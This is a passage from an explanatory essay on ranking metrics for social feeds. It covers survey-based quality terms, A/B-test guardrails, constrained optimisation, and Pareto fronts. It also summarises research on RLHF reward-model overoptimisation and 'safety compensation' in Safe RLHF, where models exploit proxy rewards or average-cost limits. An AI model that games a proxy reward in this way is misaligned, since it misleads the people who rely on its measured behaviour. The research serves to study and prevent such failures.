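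Nobody used these feeds, and each drew on a pool of only about 20 posts, half of them chosen for engagement. With a larger pool, users might have picked civil posts from the other party. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives this idea some support. Young adults who built their own news feeds still included a similar amount of news from the other side, even though their choices resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than a random selection did. So ranking by stated preference doesn't have to narrow what people see.

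### Rewarding agreement across political divides

*Diverse engagement* is engagement from people who usually disagree, such as supporters of opposing parties. Platforms can measure it with data they already have, and it gives little credit to a post that pleases one side by attacking the other. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those with a uniform one. Twitter's Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, prioritizes corrections that people on both sides of an issue rate as helpful. In 2022 the company's researchers found that these notes did better on both helpfulness and correcting false information.

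Independent researchers have tested related terms on real feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility towards the other party's supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That change is small, but it would undo about two and a half years of the average growth in this gap among Americans. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Users reported a slightly worse experience (by 0.038 standard deviations),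 and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

The five alternatives did not all have the same drawbacks. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. It reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations and had no statistically significant effect on users' experience. Another inserted news from 95 credible sources and reduced hostility by about as much, but it worsened users' experience by 0.068 standard deviations. The alternative closest to diverse engagement replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted average Republicans and average Democrats would value. It did not significantly reduce hostility on its own, and people spent less time on X.

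These effects may understate what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on desktop computers. But they may also overstate how well the added terms work, because the sample included only people who kept the extension for at least a week.

A smaller experiment on the social network Bluesky found a gain in enjoyment. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters, and favoured constructive dialogue. Its users saw less toxic content than those with an engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. However, the researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves, and one that a company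 has tuned for years might be harder to beat.

None of these researchers put well-being into the score, and it is hard to see how anyone could in the same way. An answer about well-being describes a person's week or life, so it cannot be used to label any one of the hundreds of posts the person saw. Cunningham and colleagues found little public information on using such answers to steer ranking, and ranking changes rarely affect well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

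### Ways to exploit the new terms

Survey answers depend on the wording. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube dealt with this in one survey by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

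A company can also get the answer it wants by choosing how to word the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can experiment until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. They also relay a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether a post is "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. This practice can reasonably be defended, since users who dislike the same posts as the company's raters provide some evidence that the raters are right. But if staff try many wordings and keep the one whose answers match the raters' judgments, the agreement is partly guaranteed and the survey is no longer an independent check.

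Reports and blocks are easier to manipulate, because anyone can use them at any time. Burrell, Kahn and colleagues found in 2019 that some Twitter users reported posts or dismissed them from their feeds to benefit themselves or a cause. If several hundred people who dislike a journalist report her posts, a formula trained on reports may show her work to fewer readers.

Some platforms have responded by capping or normalising these signals. For example, they might limit the total weight of reports on one post, or give less weight to a person who reports constantly. Platforms have also explored trust scores for individual users, which help decide whether a report should lower a post's rank immediately or go to a human reviewer. However, a cap also reduces the effect of a genuine surge of complaints, and patient attackers could first build up high trust scores by filing honest reports.

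Complaints from a diverse set of users are probably harder to fake, because attackers would need accounts with different histories. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of users, totaled for each posting account, were good at identifying low-quality content. Using them improved answers about whether content was high quality by more than 2%.

A random survey is harder to flood because the platform decides who gets the question. But people who post can still game the model that predicts survey answers, as with the quiz in the four-item example. If they learn which features raise predicted "worth your time" answers, they can add those features without making their posts more worthwhile.

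The browser experiment could not test for this, because the people writing the posts had no reason to change them. Stray and colleagues suggest that creators may write more constructively if widely used algorithms reward it. Some probably would, just as political parties wrote angrier posts after 2018, but others might only learn to sound compassionate and curious.

Facebook's two-year holdout comes closest to a real test. The formula kept its quality terms for everyone outside the holdout group, so clickbait publishers had a motive and two years to find ways around them. At the end, users whose feeds had the terms were still more active than those in the holdout group. Facebook could also update its classifiers during that time, so the result is stronger evidence for quality terms that a company maintains than for terms it leaves unchanged.

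## Guardrail metrics in product experiments

The quality and survey terms in a ranking formula affect what users see every time they open the feed. A company can also leave such a metric out of the formula and use it only to judge new versions of the product. In an *A/B test*, a random group of users gets the new version while a control group keeps the old one, and the company compares the two groups on a list of metrics. A guardrail limits how much worse one of those metrics may be for the group with the new version than for the control group.

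Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give an example from Spotify, where they work. A team wants people to play more music, so its *success metric* is minutes of music played. The guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, because extra music listening gains the company little if it only replaces podcast listening.

### The non-inferiority test

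There are two ways to test a guardrail, which Schultzberg calls philosophical opposites in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*. An *inferiority test* blocks the launch if there is statistically significant evidence that the metric got worse. A *non-inferiority test* allows the launch only if there is evidence that any deterioration in the metric is no larger than a margin m.

For the non-inferiority test, the team sets m before the experiment. Afterwards it has an estimate d of the change's effect and a standard error s, which measures how far d is likely to be from the truth. The team accepts the change only if the lower confidence bound is above −m. With a one-sided 5% error rate, the condition is:

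d − 1.645s > −m

Suppose m is 1% of sales and sales fall by an estimated 0.3%. If the standard error is 0.2%, the lower bound is −0.63% and the change passes. If the standard error is 0.5%, the bound is −1.12% and the change fails, because the data can't rule out a loss of more than 1%. An inferiority test would pass the change in both cases, since neither result is significantly below zero. *Lesson 1* of Spotify's course on guardrails warns that with a small enough sample "everything can be neutral".

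Teams choose the margin rather than deriving it from statistics. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* calls it a product decision about how much harm to one metric a team will accept for a gain on another. The margin is therefore a rough exchange rate, like a weight in a blended score, except that it has no effect until the loss nears the limit.

### Spotify's rule for a whole experiment

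An experiment with several metrics needs a rule for turning many results into one decision. Spotify recommends a launch only if all of these hold:

- at least one success metric has significantly improved;
- every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test;
- no success or guardrail metric, nor any other metric on a watch list, has significantly deteriorated;
- the experiment has passed checks on its own validity, such as whether the two groups have the intended sizes.

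The rule must keep the probability of launching a change that doesn't help to at most α, and the probability of rejecting a good change to at most β. With S success metrics, a useless change has S chances to appear successful by luck, so Spotify tests each metric at the stricter level α/S. Guardrails don't need this correction because they must all pass, which means adding one never makes a bad launch more likely.

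However, each extra guardrail makes it more likely that a team will reject a good change by accident. *Power* is the probability that a test gives a favourable result when that result is correct. To keep the overall risk of rejecting a good change below β with G guardrails, the team must design each test for a power of 1 − β/(G + 1), and slightly higher if it includes the checks for deterioration and validity. Schultzberg and colleagues found no earlier discussion of this correction in the literature on online experiments.

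The simulated experiments had five success metrics and five guardrails, and the goal was to approve at least 80% of good changes. When the metrics were independent, the decision rule approved only 26% of good changes without the corrections and 86% with them. These error rates are guarantees about the metrics, so a team can't use them to judge whether the metrics cover what users care about.

Companies often discuss an experiment that fails a guardrail before deciding whether to stop it. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports that guardrails at the rental platform flag about 25 experiments a month, and that the company stops about five of them after review. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect regressions, but the same page includes in that figure experiments whose success metric didn't improve. Spotify also sells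 experimentation software, so the figure is poor evidence of how much harm guardrails prevent.

### Small losses that add up

A guardrail limits the loss from each launch, but a product may have hundreds of launches a year. Suppose the margin is 0.5% and twenty successive launches each reduce a quality metric by 0.2%. Each loss is within the margin, but together they reduce the metric by 3.9% (0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.961).

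Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?* gives a similar example in which fifty changes each slow an app by 5 milliseconds, or 250 milliseconds in total. None of the tests shows the total slowdown because each control group already has the earlier changes. Medical researchers call the same process *bio-creep*. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A but within the margin, and drug C is slightly worse than drug B, C may be worse than A by more than the margin, even though no trial has compared them.

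Spotify's separate check for deterioration helps, but not enough. In the simulated design, 14 such checks share a 5% false-alarm rate. If a metric's standard error is 0.1%, a true loss of 0.2% would still get past both tests on that metric about three times in four.

The twenty-launch example assumes that every launch makes the guardrail metric worse. If gains and losses of 0.2% were equally common, they would mostly cancel out. But losses are probably more common for loading time, since new features usually add code. They may also be more common for quality on a content platform. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found negative correlations between quality and predicted engagement, so a team that picks changes for engagement will tend to pick ones that reduce quality.

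A year-long holdout addresses this by comparing users who got all twenty changes with users who got none. The combined loss of 3.9% is about twenty times the loss from one launch, so detecting it takes roughly 1/380 as many users at the same level of noise. However, the holdout doesn't show which launches caused the loss.

An easier method is to add up the estimated guardrail effects of everything the company launched, as Spotify suggests. But this total is likely to understate the harm, because a damaging change is more likely to launch if luck made it look harmless. Goetz-Weiss and Cai explain in *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments* that adding up the gains of winning experiments overstates the benefit for a similar reason, since changes with lucky estimates are more likely to win. In the example with a standard error of 0.1%, the twenty estimated losses would add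 up to about 3.2% on average, when the true losses add up to 4%.

Companies can also track the metric's absolute level over months, although it may change for reasons unrelated to any launch. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drug trials, recommends basing margins partly on the original drug's results against placebo. Similarly, a platform could limit the total worsening from all launches to, say, 1% a year, which the first five launches in the example would reach.

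### More guardrails and wider margins

Adding guardrails to protect more of what users care about also makes harmless changes harder to launch. If ten independent guardrails each have 90% power, a harmless change has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all ten.

Raising that to 90% would require about 99% power in each test, which takes 84% more users or a 36% wider margin. More users mean a longer experiment or fewer experiments at once. A wider margin requires neither, so there is a constant temptation to widen it.

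Some advice on guardrail metrics lets sample size influence the margin for acceptable harm. Spotify recommends a margin large enough to test with the available sample and small enough to represent a genuine tolerance for harm, but these requirements can conflict. Airbnb can set a higher threshold for experiments that include a smaller share of users. According to InfoQ, this lets all experiments finish in a similar time, a reason unrelated to how much harm is acceptable. Drug research has the same problem. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, notes that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials.

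Teams can also drop the demanding test. In *Neutral Is Not Free*, Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta (2026) write that acceptable margins are usually much smaller than the effects teams look for in success metrics, so the necessary sample sizes are notoriously hard to reach. Practitioners therefore often check only whether the confidence interval overlaps zero, a weaker rule that treats a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Teams may also leave a metric out altogether. Schultzberg and colleagues have seen experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail because it would need too large a sample.

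Spotify lets a company fix the guardrails and margins for a whole product area in advance, so no team can choose a convenient margin after seeing its results. Guardrails are also more likely to all pass when they are correlated. In the Spotify simulation, five guardrails with 80% power each all passed 33% of the time when they were independent and 77% of the time when they were almost perfectly correlated. Where many metrics overlap, a correction based on the effective number of independent tests can considerably reduce the amount of data needed.

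A pooled test combines several guardrails into one index and tests the index. The probability of passing no longer shrinks with every added metric, but a gain on one part of the index can hide a loss on another. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender system in which an AI agent judges experiments using composite "economic-exchange" metrics instead of vetoes on single metrics. It blocks severe deteriorations and sends moderate ones to human reviewers. This should reject fewer useful changes, but a guardrail made of exchange rates between metrics is close to a blended score for launch decisions.

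### Guardrails too noisy to protect anything

Well-being and polarisation are hard to use as guardrails for a social network because ranking changes barely affect them, even though they seem like natural choices, being closer to the goal than clicks are. Cunningham and colleagues report typical effects below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, and a launch test usually lasts one or two weeks.

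If a platform gets 1,000 survey answers from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045 standard deviations, nearly as large as the biggest effect the platform can expect. A guardrail that uses an inferiority test would then pass a change that lowers well-being by 0.05 standard deviations about 70% of the time, compared with 95% for a harmless change.

A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05 would instead reject 70% of harmless changes. To pass 90% of them with the same sample, the team would have to widen the margin to 0.13, more than twice the harm it was trying to prevent. A change that lowers well-being by 0.05 would then pass more than half the time. Keeping the margin at 0.05 with 90% power takes about 6,900 answers per group, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 171,000. Large platforms could collect that many for an important decision, but could hardly do so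 for every launch. An internal Facebook document that Cunningham and colleagues cite calls such measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

More data won't help if the metric doesn't respond to the harm. Medical researchers use the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. As *Through the looking glass* explains, a non-inferiority trial without it may show no difference between two drugs and so count as a success. The European Medicines Agency suggests adding a placebo group where possible. A platform could similarly make a change it knows to be harmful and check whether the guardrail moves.

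A large experiment suggests that polarisation might fail such a check. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. They found no measurable effect on beliefs about false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation. The exposure may do little harm, or its effects may take longer than three months to appear or fade. Either way, a polarisation guardrail would probably not have reacted to this large change in exposure.

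Narrower measures are more useful at launch. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works", meaning that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it quite difficult to improve general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% while general well-being did not change. Another Instagram test found that, according to users, recent changes had made bullying less severe but no less common. Measuring effects on particular groups can also help, because a 1% average effect may be a 10% effect on a tenth of users. But each narrow metric covers only a small part of the goal, and using several brings back the problem of having many guardrails.

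### Which metric gets the protection

Even with perfect data, a guardrail can fail if its metric doesn't track true value. In the four-item example, replacing B (the friend's update) with D (the quiz built to win good survey answers) raises both engagement E and the predicted survey answer S from 7 to 8. The change passes whichever metric is the guardrail, although the true value V falls by 4. Changing back would lower both metrics, so the platform would reject it.

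The choice of guardrail still makes a large difference to the other possible changes. Suppose the margin is half a point. Six replacements among the four items raise E, and all six lower V. If S is the guardrail, it blocks five of them and allows only B to D. If the team instead tries to raise S and uses E as the guardrail, six replacements raise S. Five of these also raise V, but the guardrail blocks those five and again allows only B to D.

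These numbers are extreme because the most engaging of the original items in the example is also the worst. But they show the effect of a guardrail on engagement when engagement and value conflict. If the platform starts with the outrage clip, a guardrail on S doesn't remove it, and a guardrail on E prevents the team from removing it.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

Facebook faced a similar conflict in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times report from that November, describes a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". The company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to call a post bad if it had a wide reach. Its staff then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and ranked those posts lower.

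In early tests, users saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of these visits, which the company called *sessions*. An internal summary said that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and that the decrease had motivated the team to try something else.

The second version applied to more posts but demoted each less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than under the first version, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved the second version. Sessions had served as a guardrail, whether or not anyone had set a formal margin, as MSI had when Zuckerberg ruled out fixes that would materially reduce it.

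Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its impact on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no decision-making authority. His statement and the internal summary can both be true, because sessions and time spent are different metrics and a metric can be decisive without being the only consideration. Several employees said they often had to show that their proposals against misinformation would not hurt growth. Jacobs's *Meta shut down an internal study* describes later court filings alleging that Meta often blocked tests of more restrictive safety features for young people over similar worries. Meta says the plaintiffs take the documents out of context.

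A guardrail on sessions can be reasonable. People may visit less because the feed has become worse for them, and a company that loses its users can't improve their feeds. The weaker version may also have done some good, since Facebook approved it to demote bad posts, but Roose and colleagues give no figures for how much of the original improvement it kept.

The length of the test also matters. The fall in sessions might have reversed over time, as the early loss of activity from Facebook's quality terms did. If so, the guardrail blocked the stronger version because of a temporary loss. Roose and colleagues don't mention a long-run test of that version, so it is unclear whether Facebook had to choose between fewer bad posts and more visits.

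## Constrained objectives

A launch guardrail can only accept or reject a change that a team has already built. A constraint applies a similar limit earlier, while the optimiser is still searching. In the four-item example, the platform would maximise engagement E on condition that the predicted survey answer S stays at or above some level c:

maximise E subject to S ≥ c

In the most common version, E and S are averages over everything the platform shows, so it can meet the limit by mixing items.

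### How a limit becomes a weight

The usual method combines the objective and the limit in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L = E + λ(S − c)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't go below zero. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep λ fixed and choose whatever gives the highest L.
2. Measure S and change λ in proportion to the shortfall, so that the new λ is λ + η(c − S), or zero if that is negative. The number η sets the size of the steps.

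While λ is fixed, this is a blended score, because λc is the same for every item and the platform ranks items by E + λS. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses the level c for S, and the algorithm finds the weight. If S is above c, λ falls, and once λ reaches zero, S no longer affects the ranking. A blend with fixed weights keeps rewarding a higher S however high it already is, so a constraint should put less pressure on S, though it also doesn't reward raising S above c.

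Suppose only items A, B and C exist, the limit is 6, η is 0.1 and λ starts at zero:

| Round | λ | Item shown | S | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | A | 3 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | A | 3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | B | 7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | B | 7 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | A | 3 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 1.0 | B | 7 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | B | 7 | −0.1 |
| 9 | 0.8 | B | 7 | −0.1 |

In round 10 λ is back at 0.7, and the cycle that began in round 6 repeats. The platform shows the outrage clip A a quarter of the time and the friend's update B otherwise, so on average S is exactly 6, engagement is 7.75 and true value V is 5.75. With smaller steps λ would settle near 0.75, the weight at which A and B have equal scores. No fixed weight reliably produces this mixture, because the platform shows only A at weights slightly below 0.75 and only B at weights slightly above it.

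The averages converge here, but the individual rounds never do. That is acceptable for a feed, but a laboratory that trains a language model this way usually releases the model from the end of training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the method guarantees convergence only for the averages, not for the final model and multipliers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update meant to make the final model converge.

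### Average limits and per-item limits

A platform could instead require S ≥ 6 for every item it shows. That rules out A, so the platform shows B. The two kinds of limit compare as follows, before and after the arrival of D, the quiz built to win good survey answers:

| Rule | A to C available | D also available |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | A: E 10, V 2 | A: E 10, V 2 |
| S averages at least 6 | 25% A, 75% B: E 7.75, V 5.75 | 40% A, 60% D: E 8.8, V 2.6 |
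| S is at least 6 for every item | B: E 7, V 7 | D: E 8, V 3 |

Under either limit, D takes B's place and most of the gain in true value disappears. With the average limit, the gain over engagement alone falls from 3.75 points to 0.6. Part of the failure has moved from outrage clips to quizzes, and the total loss is only slightly smaller than with no limit.

The self-adjusting weight makes this a little worse. D scores 8 on the survey, which makes the limit easier to meet, so λ falls from 0.75 to 0.4. The quizzes' surplus on S then allows the platform to show more outrage clips than before. With the weight fixed at 0.75, the platform would have shown D every time, for a true value of 3. An algorithm that lowers a metric's weight whenever the metric looks good will also lower it when somebody has learned to game the metric.

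Per-item limits give a higher true value in both columns, but they aren't always preferable. People may give a low survey rating to a report about a flood in their town and still need to see it, and an average limit allows some items like that. A per-item limit makes more sense when one bad item does serious damage regardless of the others. For example, if a chatbot explains to one user how to make a poison, giving other users harmless recipes doesn't offset the harm.

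### Safe RLHF

The same problem with averages arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*, which trains a language model against a reward model. Human raters usually want answers to be both helpful and harmless, and these qualities can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

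They therefore had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% for a single ranking covering both. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings. The workers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, so the cost model learned to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

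The researchers wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer, so they limited the average cost instead. The multiplier on cost rises when a moving average of the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. They update the multiplier's logarithm, so the multiplier can become very small but never zero.

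The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of answers to their test prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful than the original. But in later rounds the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers, added the prompts that had worked and collected new labels, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint.

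A comparison with fixed weights isolates its effect better. The researchers trained models on reward minus ν times cost, with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low or high values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements. This is somewhat surprising, since in theory the constrained optimum also has the highest score under some fixed weight. Perhaps that weight lay between the values they tried. Moskovitz and colleagues, who also found that constraints did better than fixed weights, suspect that changing the weights during training is itself useful.

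Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, object to setting the limit on average cost. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. They call this *safety compensation*. To test for it, they took a model that already met the limit but gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training with the same kind of limit did not make it safer.

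The paper's remedy replaces each answer's cost C with max(C, 0). An extremely cautious refusal then counts the same as an answer that is only just safe, so it can't offset a harmful one. Training on this penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers, but it doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe. The paper describes such a guarantee as notoriously difficult and perhaps impossible to achieve.

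*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a similar formula but applies it to the average cost, with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the limit. This removes the need for an adjustable multiplier, but safe answers can still offset unsafe ones in the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the recent method RAD constrains the distribution of costs, not only its average.

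### Errors at the limit

Even a per-item limit applies only to measured harm. Suppose a platform has twenty items, two at each level of true harm from 1 to 10, and its classifier rates one item at each level a point too high and the other a point too low. More harmful items are more engaging, and the platform shows the most engaging item with a measured harm of 5 or less. That item has a true harm of 6.

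That item has a true harm of 6. The classifier's errors average zero over all twenty items and −0.2 over the ten that pass, but its error on the one the platform shows is −1. This happens even if nobody looks for the classifier's mistakes. Among items with the same measured harm, those with understated harm are more engaging, so an optimiser that maximises engagement will favour them.

A larger pool of items makes the problem worse, because it contains rarer and larger errors. If the classifier underrates one item in a thousand by four points, an item with a true harm of 9 can pass.

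In the twenty-item example, lowering the limit to 4 would solve the problem, since the most harmful item to pass would then have a true harm of 5. But this works only because no error is larger than one point. A designer who doesn't know how large the errors can be can't tell how much margin to leave.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin to Safe RLHF to allow for a different error, which comes from measuring the average cost on a limited number of prompts. Repeated checks on the same prompts during training can make a model look safer than it is, so they require the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the limit. After training, they test the model on held-out prompts, and if they can't be confident that its average cost is within the limit, the method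 returns no model. They report that it produced safe models with high probability in tests on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

However, the final test uses the same cost model as the training, so it can catch an unlucky sample of prompts but not a mistake in the cost model itself. Remeasuring the item with a true harm of 6 would likewise give 5 every time. In Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about 4% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, and about 15% in the second. But the final figure of 2.45% harmful answers came from human labels, so anything the language model gained from the cost model's errors did not undo the improvement.

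### Capping rewards at their turning points

Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to keep training from raising a reward past the point where the reward is informative. They trained GPT-2, a small and now old language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two component rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched what a person had written. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. They evaluated the lines with an average of several other measures of vocabulary and variety instead of human ratings.

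Moskovitz and colleagues trained models on each of the two rewards alone and recorded the evaluation score during training to find that reward's turning point. In both cases the score rose and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues had found. Moskovitz and colleagues then plotted the score against both rewards at once, fitted a smooth surface to the points and took its peak. The peak did not match the two separate turning points, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards, since training on one also changes the other. Limits taken from the joint peak worked better than limits taken from the separate turning points.

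The two most successful versions kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2, on condition that each reward reached its turning point, rather than maximising the rewards. One allowed a reward to go higher, while the other required it to stay at the turning point and allowed negative multipliers, so that training would push a reward back down if it overshot.

Both achieved better evaluation scores than a weighted sum with fixed weights, although the researchers allowed ten preliminary runs for tuning in each case. The version that held rewards at their turning points did slightly better by the end, and it was more stable than the weighted sum when training lasted three times as long. A more obvious design, which maximised a weighted sum while keeping each reward below its cap, did less well, probably because its training was unstable.

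The caps had to be fairly accurate. When the researchers set them 10% too low, performance rose quickly but levelled off at a lower score. Caps set 10% too high pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Finding accurate caps requires some access to the goal, or at least to a better measure of it, and a laboratory with that access could instead stop training when quality starts to fall. Capping has an advantage over stopping early only when there are several rewards, because each may stop being useful at a different time.

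A later test of capping the proxy reward was less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against one proxy reward and tracked a separate gold reward, as Gao and colleagues had. The cap kept the proxy near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was also unstable, a known weakness of Lagrangian methods, and one such method collapsed in a 2026 test.

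A cap can fail in this way because many different answers have the same proxy score. In experiments by Dai, Chen and colleagues, the proxy predicted the gold model's preference for 75.91% of comparisons when answers resembled its training data, but only 58.10% when they did not. Holding the score steady doesn't stop the model from drifting towards unfamiliar answers. The researchers were promoting a rival method that discourages such answers directly, and they used only one reward, so they did not test capping where it should help most. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat a steady proxy score as evidence of steady quality.

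### Automatic limits at YouTube

*ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Automated Constraint Targeting, which YouTube uses to keep several secondary metrics above minimum levels. YouTube's ranking models change constantly, and a seemingly unrelated change can push one of these metrics below its minimum. Engineers previously had to correct the weights by hand in each experiment.

The system looks for the smallest weights that keep every metric at or above its minimum. If a metric would meet its minimum without any weight, its weight is zero. A Lagrange multiplier falls to zero on the same principle, although YouTube finds the weights by trying many values instead of adjusting them step by step.

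To predict the effect of each set of weights, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidate videos in prominent positions on a small share of requests and records how users respond. For any proposed formula, the system can then work out which video in each pair would have ranked higher and average the metric over those videos. Across 100 past experiments, the predictions for one metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the measured change. YouTube repeats this process regularly, for example daily, and produces a separate formula for each experiment. All the versions compared therefore have to meet the same limits, so a new version can't appear better just by worsening a secondary metric.

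In a live test, the engineers changed a model in a way they knew would reduce one metric, which they describe only as a property of videos. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights. The smaller fall was still nearly three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes. For a second metric, which affects the mix of video formats, automatic weights reduced the change from 0.39% to 0.03%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

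These results show that the system can largely hold a metric steady, which is all Chang and colleagues set out to test. They don't report whether users were better off. If creators learned to raise one of the secondary metrics without making better videos, the system would presumably reduce that metric's weight at the next update, just as λ fell when the quiz was introduced.

### Who sets the limit

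None of these algorithms can determine how much harm is acceptable. Chittepu and colleagues leave the limit to the user, and Chang and colleagues take YouTube's minimum levels as given, without explaining who chose them or why. Moskovitz and colleagues come closest to deriving limits from evidence, but only because they had an evaluation score to consult.

The multiplier is somewhat useful because it measures how much engagement falls as the limit gets stricter. With items A to C and an average limit of 6, λ is 0.75, so raising the limit to 7 lowers engagement by 0.75 points. But the multiplier doesn't measure the resulting change in true value. Before D arrives, raising the limit to 7 increases true value from 5.75 to 7. After D arrives, the same change lowers engagement by only 0.4 points but increases true value by just 0.2. A manager who looked only at the multiplier would think that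 tightening the limit had become more worthwhile.

Once D is available, an average limit of up to 8 can't raise true value above 3. If the limit is above 8, the platform has to start showing the long explainer C, and it loses 4 points of engagement for each point of S it gains. Fixing the survey prediction so that quizzes no longer score 8 would sacrifice much less.

Safe RLHF retrained its cost model each round on newly collected answers and tightened the average cost limit from 0 to −3 after the first round. Zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, but −3 is hard to interpret because it has no fixed meaning outside a particular cost model and may represent a different degree of caution after retraining. A limit such as "human reviewers should find no more than 2% of answers harmful" would be easier for outsiders to debate and would keep its meaning when the cost model changes.

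Revising a limit can also take a lot of computation if the model has to be trained again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates an answer. That should make it easier to correct a limit that turns out to be wrong, but also to relax one that has become inconvenient.

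## Pareto approaches and the choice of a point on the front

With a blended score or a constraint, a company has to decide how much the survey prediction S matters before the platform picks an item. Pareto methods postpone that decision. They keep only the Pareto front, the options that no other option *dominates* by being at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The company can discard the rest without deciding how many points of engagement a point of S is worth.

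A Pareto front can contain many options. Items A, B and C are all on the front of E and S, because each step from A to C lowers engagement and raises the survey prediction. Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) point out in *E Pluribus Unum* that without further assumptions, no option on a front counts as the best.

Adding metrics puts more options on the front. If 1,000 options have independent random scores on two metrics, an average of seven or eight will be on the front. With five metrics the average is about 157, and with ten it is about 765. Real metrics usually overlap, which reduces the number. Even so, *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger, 2022) warns that with many objectives, a search based on dominance has little basis for choosing between options.

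### Options that no weighted sum selects

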